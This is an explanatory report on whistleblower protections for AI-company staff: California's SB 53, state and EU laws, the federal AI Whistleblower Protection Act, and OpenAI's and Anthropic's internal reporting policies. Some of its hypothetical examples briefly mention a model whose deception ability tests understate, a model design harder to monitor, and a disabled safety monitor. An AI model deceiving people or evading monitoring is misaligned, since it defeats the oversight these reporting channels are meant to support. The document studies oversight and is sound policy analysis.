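Wiener's bill was much broader until a few days before the final votes. After the working group's report, an analysis for the California Legislature still described protection for both employees and contractors. Amendments between 2 and 5 September removed contractors and replaced "employee" with the narrower "covered employee". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, explains that these and other changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. The other changes included cutting the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropping a requirement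 for independent audits from 2030.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who could report a danger that breaks no law | Employees and officers, plus contractors and unpaid advisers working on the risks | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Size of the danger | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
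| Recipients in government | Attorney general, Labor Commissioner | Attorney general, federal authorities |
| What the attorney general can do with a report | Publish it, without the confidential parts | Pass it to other officials, and publish anonymous yearly totals |
| State fine for retaliation | Up to $10,000 | Up to $10,000 |

The public doesn't know who asked for the amendments. The San Francisco Public Press requested records from the legislature but got only letters to committees, in which opponents strongly objected to the earlier whistleblower clause. Wiener said he couldn't recall the details. His staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and "technical assistance" from Anthropic, which supported the bill. A year earlier, David Evan Harris had warned the Senate subcommittee at Saunders's hearing that lobbyists would get well-intentioned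 AI bills rewritten at the last minute until they were meaningless.

Winshell (2025) argued in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that under the final law, a company could legally have disciplined, sued or dismissed many well-known AI whistleblowers, because the law did not cover their jobs or because they spoke before anyone was hurt. The Signals Network, which supports technology whistleblowers, and the campaign group Oakland Privacy had both backed early drafts, and told him they were disappointed with the final version.

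The first half of his criticism is right, but the second is largely mistaken because he confuses two definitions. The list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, determines whose jobs qualify for protection. People in those jobs can report a catastrophic risk, which by definition hasn't happened yet. A tester who has good reason to think that next month's model could help someone release a pathogen can go to the attorney general at once.

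Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said an employee would need a "crystal ball" to show that a danger would cause enough damage. This is an exaggeration too, since the employee needs only reasonable cause, not proof. But it's hard to reasonably believe that an accident would injure 60 people rather than 40, and an employee who isn't sure may well stay quiet.

Wiener defended the law as a bold step that protected reports of unsafe practices even when they were legal, and said it was the first law he knew of to do so. The Public Press pointed out that federal aviation, motor vehicle and railway laws have long protected such reports, and that they cover contractors. California's health care law is also broader than the AI law.

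Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's three sponsoring organisations, gave a more practical defence. He told the Public Press that if the law protected too many people, more of them would use it unfairly against companies, and that the sponsors took the laboratories' worries about trade secrets seriously. The point about trade secrets isn't convincing, because the law protects reports only to officials and to people inside the company, and it exempts those reports from public records requests. A contractor who used it wouldn't be giving secrets to competitors. The sponsors may have judged that a narrow law was better than a second veto, which would be a reasonable defence, though Gandhi didn't offer it.

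Others thought the law went too far. *More on SB 53*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control, argued that the law's whistleblower provisions have serious side effects and that California workers already had significant general protections. Those protections covered reports of illegal conduct, but not reports of dangers that broke no law.

### The first year

No lawsuit under SB 53's whistleblower provisions had become public by the autumn of 2026. Whistleblowers may still have used them without the public knowing, because the attorney general can keep reports confidential and doesn't have to publish the first yearly figures until January 2027.

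One dismissal at OpenAI shows how little the law covers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the company fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denied. Even if her objections were the real reason, child safety isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so she would have needed to report a violation of some law to be protected.

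SB 53's future is also uncertain. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If SB 53 were overridden, Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it applies to every industry, but companies would no longer have the new AI duties whose violations employees can report.

### How much SB 53 owes to former staff

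Nobody involved in passing SB 53 publicly credited the former OpenAI staff. The legislature's findings refer to the working group and to testimony at legislative hearings. Senator Scott Wiener's office also credited the working group in a press release, *What They Are Saying*. The Assembly committee's analysis cites Kokotajlo, but only in a footnote that lists "AI 2027" among predictions of when AGI might arrive.

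The best evidence of a connection is that SB 53's rules on the anonymous channel, with its monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors, are nearly the same as those in SB 1047, the bill that Saunders and Kokotajlo campaigned for. A website that carries the sponsors' press release on the veto also hosts Saunders and Kokotajlo's letter, which suggests that the sponsors found it useful. The National Law Review wrote that the SB 1047 clause moved towards addressing the concerns of the Right to Warn letter's signatories.

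Wiener introduced SB 1047 before Kokotajlo left OpenAI and four months before the Right to Warn letter, so the former staff didn't start the bill. They may have strengthened support for it or helped shape its later versions.

One change in SB 53 looks like a response to OpenAI's exit agreements. California's general whistleblower law forbade employers to prevent reports through a "rule, regulation, or policy". SB 53 adds "contract" to that list, and separately forbids developers to enter into contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting violations of the law. No public record explains the change, and contracts that silence staff are common in other industries, but OpenAI's were the best-known example when Wiener wrote the bill.

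Under SB 53, OpenAI could not have used its old exit agreements to stop a covered employee from going to the attorney general, and taking her vested equity for doing so would probably have counted as retaliation. But the law doesn't stop a company from asking for a promise never to criticise it in a newspaper, so it wouldn't have made the agreements illegal altogether. It also doesn't mention former employees, so it's unclear how much it helps people who have already left.

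### New York and Illinois

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI models, in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Public Press reported that OpenAI and a political group partly funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, lobbied her to align it with SB 53. The state relies on its existing law, rather than the RAISE Act, for whistleblowers.

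That law, section 740 of New York's Labor Law, is much better for an AI researcher. It protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who report something they reasonably believe to be illegal or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". LawAI notes that harm to a single person can be enough. People can report to a supervisor or a public body, including a member of Congress. They must normally try to tell their employer first, but not if the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe that a supervisor already knows and won't act.

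New York's legislature broadened section 740 in 2021, so the change did not result from the former OpenAI staff's advocacy. The law is of limited use to their former colleagues, most of whom work in San Francisco under California law.

Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of illegal conduct. Illinois is now another exception. Since January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act, which applies to all industries, has also covered employees who believe in good faith that they are reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An Illinois researcher therefore doesn't depend on the state's AI measure, SB 315, for this protection.

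### The European Union

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive requires every member state to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain areas. From 2 August 2026, article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that Act. The EU settled the text of article 87 before the resignations of May 2024, so the campaign that followed them did not influence it.

The directive covers more people than any of the American laws. Besides employees, it protects contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report. LawAI thinks the protection of relatives would matter in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

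A person must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach that has happened or is very likely to happen. A danger that breaks no rule isn't enough, so New York's law is broader. But staff can report breaches of the AI Act, which requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules.

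The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on these models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously to submit reports in any official EU language, attach documents and answer the office's follow-up questions. Anyone who used it before August 2026 could expect confidentiality, but didn't yet have the directive's protection against retaliation for reporting a breach of the AI Act.

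The directive also comes closest to what the Right to Warn letter asked for. A whistleblower can go to the press if she has reported a breach to the authorities and they haven't taken appropriate action within the deadline, usually three months. She can go to the press immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger. Revealing a trade secret is lawful if she meets the directive's conditions and reasonably believed that doing so was necessary to expose the breach. An employer can't make her waive these rights by contract.

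An OpenAI employee in Dublin can rely on the directive through Irish law, but one in San Francisco almost certainly can't. She can still use the AI Office's tool, and the AI Act applies to OpenAI because it offers its models in Europe. But if the company dismissed her for using the tool, she would have to rely on American law, and section 1102.5 protects reports about violations of federal, state and local rules, not European ones.

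OpenAI has made one European promise that applies wherever someone works, by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's signs of a healthy approach to risk include not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from the company's models. A dismissed researcher in California couldn't sue OpenAI for breaking the code, but the AI Office could ask the company for an explanation.

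## The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. The bill would protect, for example, a researcher in San Francisco who warns a senator about a dangerous but lawful AI model. SB 53 may not protect that researcher. The bill has sponsors from both parties, but Congress had not passed it by the start of December 2026.

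### Who and what the bill covers

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would bar employers from dismissing, demoting, threatening, blacklisting or otherwise punishing current or former employees and independent contractors for certain reports about AI. These workers wouldn't need a safety job to be protected, whereas SB 53 protects people who report a danger that breaks no law only if they have one.

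The bill also covers employers outside the AI industry. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays a person for work, so it could protect a nurse who reports a hospital for ignoring dangerous errors in its diagnostic software. It excludes common products with embedded AI, such as word processors.

A covered individual could report an "AI security vulnerability", which is any lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire "emerging" AI technology. The lapse doesn't have to break a law or have led to a theft. To count as "emerging", the technology must match or exceed what is generally considered the state of the art at the time, so an engineer who reported poor protection for a model that competitors had overtaken a year earlier might not qualify.

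She could also report an "AI violation", which is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The danger provision addresses the Right to Warn letter's main complaint about whistleblower law. She doesn't have to be right, as long as her belief is reasonable.

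Federal whistleblower law has used the phrase "substantial and specific" danger for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts haven't taken it to require a catastrophe. The threshold is therefore lower than SB 53's. But judges who apply the phrase to federal employees consider how likely, imminent and serious the harm is. A researcher who told a senator that AGI might one day wipe out humanity would probably fail this test, even though the Right to Warn letter named that risk. A researcher who reported that a model due for release next month gave working instructions for a nerve agent would probably pass.

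The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General, and any member or committee of Congress. It also protects internal reports to a supervisor or to anyone at the company the employee reasonably believes can investigate or stop the problem. People who testify in government investigations are protected too, so a current employee could give a Senate committee the same testimony William Saunders gave after he left OpenAI. The bill doesn't protect reports to journalists or the public.

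### How a complaint would proceed

If a company dismissed an engineer a week after she wrote to her senator, she would first complain to the Labor Department, which would follow the procedure in a 2000 whistleblower law for airline workers. The burdens of proof would be the same as in a lawsuit under SB 53, so she would have to show only that her letter contributed to the dismissal. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Murray v. UBS Securities* that whistleblowers under a financial law with the same rules don't have to prove that their employer meant to retaliate.

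If the department doesn't reach a final decision within 180 days, and she hasn't caused the delay in bad faith, she can sue in federal court and have a jury decide the case. The National Whistleblower Center, in *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, considers this critical because administrative cases often take a long time. If the department rules against her within 180 days, she can appeal but doesn't get a jury.

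The bill's deadlines for suing are confusing. It bars a lawsuit filed more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after the person learned the important facts, and in any case after ten years. In their July 2026 analysis, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues interpret this as whichever of the first two deadlines is later. A company could argue for the earlier one, which would give a dismissed engineer three years instead of six. But the ten-year limit would then have no effect, so Gitau and colleagues are probably right.

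A much shorter deadline may matter more than the six years that Legal 500 emphasised. An engineer has to complain to the Labor Department before she can sue, and the bill sets no time limit of its own for that complaint. The airline law allows 90 days. If a court applied that limit, an engineer who spent four months looking for a lawyer would lose her case.

A whistleblower who won her case would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that covered her legal costs. The judge or the Labor Department could add any other appropriate remedy. She wouldn't receive a reward like those the SEC pays, and the company wouldn't pay a fine.

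No contract, company policy or condition of employment could waive these rights, and an employer couldn't force a whistleblower into private arbitration before she sought relief.

### Three sample disclosures

In the first example, an engineer at a large AI developer in California finds that hundreds of colleagues can copy the files that contain its newest model. She reports this to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the company fires her.

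No general federal law protects her. Securities law might have protected her if she had told the SEC that the company was misleading investors. She might also have a claim if the company held federal contracts, because a 2013 law protects contractors' employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But that law covers only reports to certain recipients, such as members of Congress and the officials who oversee the contract, and usually not to the FTC.

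SB 53 would protect an employee who reported poor model security if the company had broken its published safety framework, which must describe how it secures unreleased models. If the company had followed the framework, she would need to be a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the poor security could lead to a catastrophe. Under Grassley's bill, a security gap around a state-of-the-art model would be enough.

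Neither SB 53 nor the bill would protect a researcher who tells a newspaper that a new model her company can lawfully release is dangerous, because neither covers disclosures to the press. Federal labour law covers complaints about working conditions, not warnings to the public.

If she had also written to her senator the day before, the bill would protect the letter but not the interview. The company would lose if the letter contributed to her dismissal, unless it could prove it would have dismissed her for the interview alone.

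The third researcher thinks her company's tests understate how well a model can deceive people, and she discusses the results with someone at a nonprofit evaluator. Existing federal law and SB 53 don't protect this conversation. Under the bill, she could argue that the evaluator's employee was an "individual working for the employer" with authority to investigate the problem. That argument is reasonable if her company had hired the evaluator to test the model, weak if the evaluator was unpaid, and hopeless if it had no connection with the company.

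| Disclosure | Existing federal law | SB 53 | Grassley's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer reports weak security over model files to the FTC | No general protection | Protected if the company broke its safety framework, or if a covered employee reasonably feared a catastrophe | Protected if the model is state of the art |
| Researcher tells a newspaper that a lawful release is dangerous | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
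| Researcher discusses a concern with a nonprofit evaluator | Not protected | Not protected | Probably not protected, unless the evaluator was working for the company |

The bill would therefore help most with private reports to the government. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* prefers the bill to SB 53 because it covers more people and more kinds of information while still protecting employers' legitimate interests.

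### What its supporters would change

Raqda Sayidali, Abra Ganz and Karl Koch supported the bill in August 2026 but thought it would help only people who had already spoken. It would make a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against someone who reported a danger to the government, but a company could still ask people to sign one, and those who didn't know it was unenforceable might keep quiet. The three cited a March 2026 report in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency, found that broad agreements had this effect. They wanted Congress to forbid such agreements in advance, as the SEC's Rule 21F-17 does.

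Under Grassley's bill, OpenAI could still have asked Daniel Kokotajlo to sign an exit agreement in April 2024. Had he signed, he could have ignored any part that stopped him from going to the government, but not the ban on criticising OpenAI in public. The bill wouldn't have protected his equity either, because OpenAI threatened it when he refused to sign, and he hadn't made a report.

The three critics also wanted the bill to list loss of equity as a form of retaliation, since a judge might consider the value of a private company's equity too speculative. The bill already forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which gives a former employee a good argument if a company cancels her vested units or excludes her from a tender offer because she went to a regulator. An explicit provision would still be better, because that argument would take years to win.

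Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median annual pay of about $557,000 for Anthropic's engineers, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. For an engineer paid that median, half of it in equity, double back pay for a year out of work would come to about $557,000 if equity is excluded and $1.1 million if it is included.

The bill also leaves out unpaid outside testers. A company can suspend their accounts if they find something embarrassing, and the bill wouldn't count it as their employer because it doesn't pay them. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking the terms of service can be a fair reason to cut someone off. This makes the gap harder to fix, because protecting every user who claims to have found a danger would make it difficult to ban people who misuse a model. Gitau and colleagues suggested a workable limit, covering only people who have access to a company's non-public system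 under a written agreement with it.

Their most important objection is to the words "failure to appropriately respond". The federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects employees who report a danger, while Grassley's bill protects those who report a failure to deal with one. They argue that an employee would have to prove both the danger and the inadequate response, and that a company could cite any token measure as an appropriate response.

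This overstates the problem a little, because a whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. The wording creates a worse problem for early warnings. Suppose a researcher discovers on Monday that a model can help someone make a pathogen, tells her manager that afternoon, and loses her job on Tuesday. The company hadn't had a chance to respond when she spoke, so it could argue that she hadn't reported a failure to respond. A sensible judge might reject that argument, but Congress could prevent it by deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues recommend.

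They proposed several other changes:

- The bill should cover violations of state AI laws as well as federal ones.
- A court should presume that a punishment is retaliation if it comes within 90 days of a report.
- Employers shouldn't be able to retaliate by withdrawing their support for a worker's visa.
- The Labor Department should be able to fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for each violation.
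- Staff should be able to go public if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious.

The fine could reach $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue, which would make it a much stronger deterrent than SB 53's maximum of $10,000. The proposal on state law would matter less in California, where employees can already report such violations under state law, than in states with weaker protection.

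The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects many disclosures that federal employees make to journalists. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to security on flights. Gitau and colleagues were therefore wrong to concede that American law had never allowed employees to take a disclosure directly to the public. If Congress protected such disclosures by employees of AI companies, it would be extending a right that government workers already have, although a private company's secrets raise different problems.

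### The case against the bill

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Lawfare that he couldn't see the bill as a giveaway to industry and that, at most, it didn't go far enough. His view is a good answer to critics who worry that the bill is too weak, but employers could object that it's too broad.

One objection is that an employee who expects to lose her job could write to a member of Congress to protect herself. A company with good reasons to fire her would then have to prove them by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard. But she would still need to reasonably believe that there was a specific danger or a violation, and a company that had recorded its complaints about her work before the letter should usually win.

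Trade secrets are a more serious concern. The bill does not protect disclosures to journalists, so it avoids most of what Joshua Achiam disliked about the Right to Warn letter. But it protects reports to any member of Congress, and under the Constitution members can reveal almost anything in a floor speech without being sued. A company might reasonably prefer that reports go to a specialist agency with a duty to keep them confidential.

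The bill could also fail to protect an employee who discloses trade secrets, because it protects only a "lawful act" of giving information. Since 2016 federal law has allowed people to disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official in order to report a suspected violation of law. A researcher who reports a danger that breaks no law can't clearly rely on this rule, so her company might claim that sending the technical details was illegal. Congress could solve this by extending the rule to the dangers the bill covers.

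Reports about lawful dangers might also lead to no action, as under SB 53. That is a good reason to pass safety rules as well, but it doesn't justify letting companies punish people for reporting.

### From introduction to the November 2026 elections

Grassley introduced the bill with Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and four other senators, Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. BillTrack50 lists Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, as a seventh sponsor. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, leads the House version, H.R. 3460, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, joined him.

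Because the bill concerns employment, the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions rather than the Judiciary Committee, which Grassley chaired. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. A year after the bill's introduction, the referral was still its last recorded action. Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* showed that only one of the committee's 23 members had cosponsored the bill.

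In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They said the amendment extended the protections to contractors, but the original text already covered them.

In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent before Congress left for the election campaign. This procedure avoids a long debate, but any senator can block it, as CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill* explains. The attempt failed. Legal 500 reported that the bill was still pending on 5 November but did not name anyone who had objected.

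Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September 2026, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). One was a bill by John Kennedy of Louisiana that would have required a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected to it on 16 September, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He said Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and he proposed a committee to study it.

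The other bill may have been Grassley's. If so, a member of his own party stopped it. Paul's argument against the kill switch would be weaker against the whistleblower bill, because that bill doesn't require companies to build anything and would help Congress learn about the technology.

The timing was also poor. Separate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). The House had left in mid-September (Associated Press, *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes*, 2026), and neither chamber planned to sit in October. Even if every senator had agreed to Grassley's request, the House couldn't have voted before the elections.

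Democrats won both chambers in November. They will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it hasn't passed the whistleblower bill by then, the bill will expire, and Grassley or someone else would have to introduce it again.

The annual defence bill was the last realistic chance before that. In November lawmakers pushed to add limits on chip exports to China, after a scandal involving the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. On 1 December it was still unclear whether the final text would include the whistleblower amendment.

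A new version should have a better chance in committee, because Democrats will choose the chairs. In the full Senate, Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate, but three Republicans sponsored the current bill. President Trump could still veto the new version. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) concludes that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

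The bill will also have a new advocate in the House. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, won a seat in November and put AI whistleblower protections on his agenda. More than two dozen House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that month to help write AI bills. Obernolte may find it harder to lead on the House version with his party in the minority, and he was already at odds with Democratic Representative Lori Trahan over changes to another AI safety bill.

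### The part former OpenAI staff played

The Institute for Law & AI writes that the controversy over OpenAI's exit paperwork helped convince employees, commentators and lawmakers that new legislation was necessary, and that this "culminated" in Grassley's bill. Consistent with this account, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) describes restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements at AI companies as the problem the bill would address.

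Former OpenAI staff seem to have had little direct part in the bill. Coons's office lists six endorsers, all organisations, including the National Whistleblower Center and Encode. There is no public evidence that any former staff helped draft the text. Saunders had asked the Senate for such a law, but so had at least one other witness.

The clearest link between the OpenAI whistleblowers and the bill is their complaint to the SEC, which reached Grassley's office ten months before he introduced the bill. Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, endorsed the bill as chairman of the National Whistleblower Center, although the bill has no equivalent of the SEC rule his complaint relied on.

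## What OpenAI and other companies changed in their own rules

While the federal whistleblower bill was pending in Congress, AI companies could have given staff much of the same protection by changing their own rules. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and replaced it with a longer one in January 2026. Anthropic published part of its policy in December 2025. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still hadn't published theirs by late January 2026.

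### OpenAI's hotline and published policy

In April 2024, OpenAI set up its Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports at any hour, according to the statement introducing its current policy (OpenAI, 2026). The hotline wasn't a response to the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements, which Vox exposed a month later. OpenAI first published the rules behind the hotline in October 2024, in a three-page policy (OpenAI, 2024).

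Under that version, staff could report an AI safety problem if it broke a law, a regulation or a company policy. OpenAI treated complaints about its other choices, including product launches, as business matters and referred them to the teams in charge. If a tester thought one week was too short to check a model for catastrophic risks but couldn't name a rule the schedule broke, OpenAI could have sent her complaint to the people who set the schedule.

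OpenAI's current policy, dated 12 January, covers any good-faith concern that its technology "could pose a risk of harm to our customers, third parties or society" (OpenAI, 2026). The tester's complaint would now qualify, and she wouldn't have to show that anyone had broken a rule.

| | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety matters covered | Violations of law or company policy | Any good-faith concern about harm |
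| Where to take them | Manager, HR, Legal or the Integrity Line | Normal discussion first, then Compliance or the Integrity Line |
| Reply | At the company's discretion | Misconduct: acknowledgement within 2 business days, update within 30 days. Safety: notice when the review ends |
| Outside authorities named | Three federal agencies, plus any other that enforces laws | Also Congress and California's attorney general |
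| Anonymity | Staff may not try to identify an anonymous reporter | OpenAI says it can't see data that would identify the reporter |

OpenAI dropped its explicit ban on trying to identify anonymous hotline users. The ban was useful because SB 53 doesn't clearly prohibit such attempts. The assurance that replaced it covers only the software's metadata, not what a report's contents reveal about its author.

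OpenAI's compliance team, which checks whether the company follows its rules, now manages the hotline and coordinates the reviews. Under the 2024 arrangement, the legal team received complaints. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised this because the same team would also have to defend the company against them. The compliance team has a weaker version of this conflict, since it also works for OpenAI.

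The deadlines apply to misconduct but not to safety concerns, and OpenAI doesn't consider its review of a safety concern a formal investigation. Compliance and subject experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If a senior executive had heard the tester's objections and approved the one-week schedule anyway, Compliance could close the case without judging whether a week was enough. Compliance could also pass the case to the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release, but the policy gives the tester no way to take it there herself.

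OpenAI's policy "strictly prohibits" retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, meaning they reasonably believe that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. Its definition of retaliation includes dismissal, demotion and subtler treatment such as deliberately isolating someone. The policy covers contractors and interns as well as employees. It mentions former staff only in an appendix on the European Union.

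### What OpenAI's staff can tell outsiders

OpenAI writes that staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority", and they don't have to tell the company first. OpenAI includes Congress, which matters because SB 53 may not protect a letter to a senator. An agency counts as an outside authority only if it enforces laws or has legal authority to receive reports. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, might not qualify, although its staff could probably understand a technical warning better than most regulators.

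The rules on talking to journalists are much stricter. The policy lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct. Only the EU appendix acknowledges that the law may protect someone who goes public, in the limited cases the EU's whistleblower directive allows. In its January 2026 statement, OpenAI said current and former staff still can't reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures, citing national security as a reason.

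On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's researchers, the researchers have to involve the company before any substantive discussion. An engineer without that approval therefore couldn't privately tell them about a problem her managers were hiding.

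Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. These terms fall well short of the "employee level" access that Sam Altman promised in September.

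thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another condition from Apollo's announcement. Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer says that a safety monitor was off for two weeks, Apollo can look for logs that prove it. If it finds none and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. This is a reasonable way to keep rumours out of a report, but it also lets OpenAI block an employee's account when the employee is the only evidence.

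### Anthropic's clauses and reporting channel

Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses, though it said it had never tied them to vested equity. In July 2024, cofounder Sam McCandlish wrote online that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said this conflicted with Anthropic's mission, and that the company had been removing the clauses from its standard agreements since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed one could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against a person who raised safety concerns.

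He regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could reveal the clause. Former staff disputed that the agreements were unclear, and one wrote that his had very explicitly forbidden him to mention the clause.

Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher who signed the Right to Warn letter, had signed one of these agreements. He writes in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months and received cash for signing. He had no equity there to lose. After the online argument had begun, he asked Anthropic to release him from both the clause and the duty to keep it secret, and it did.

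When the Right to Warn letter came out that June, he had said he had nothing to warn about at Anthropic. A clause he couldn't mention barred him from criticising the company at the time. His statement may well have been true, but readers judging it couldn't know about the clause.

Anthropic has had an anonymous channel since at least mid-2024 for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. It published the channel's rules in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports go through an outside company's software to the officer in charge of the RSP, or to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, if they concern that officer. She is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, so an employee with a complaint about him might not trust either route.

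AIWI called the policy partial because the policy doesn't cover violations of law, which Anthropic handles under rules it hasn't published. Anthropic also writes the RSP and updated it in February 2026. If an update removes a commitment, staff can no longer use the channel to report that the company has broken it.

In a July 2026 summary, Anthropic describes two further channels, an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements.

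Anthropic gives staff more freedom than OpenAI does to talk to at least one evaluator. In October 2026 it agreed to give METR "employee-like access", according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The company said employees should share information with METR, except for certain categories such as the internal design of models, which it considered too likely to leak. A researcher could tell METR about a failed test without asking permission, but couldn't describe a new design that she believed would make a model harder to monitor.

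### The campaign for publication

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which runs the Third Opinion service, launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies on 25 July 2025. Its German host organisation, Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), announced that OpenAI was the only leading AI company to have published its whistleblowing policy. More than 35 signatories joined the campaign. By December, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral, four of the six companies that AIWI tracks, still hadn't published theirs.

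xAI gave its reason in a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It had a policy but kept it private because it applied only to xAI employees. That isn't a good reason, since people considering a job at xAI would also want to know what happens to staff who object. In the Future of Life Institute (2025) survey that November, xAI's policy was still private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it expected to share more "in the near future", and did so the next month.

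AIWI's *AI Companies*, the campaign's main page, also asks companies to publish results, such as how many reports they received and how many of the people who made them later left. None of the six did this. By comparison, a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. AIWI also cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three. That is a bad sign for Google DeepMind, but it doesn't show what rules apply there.

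AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company. AIWI and outside experts had reviewed the 2024 version and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations, five of which they considered critical. AIWI found that the new version fully or partly addressed eight of the 13, including three of the critical ones.

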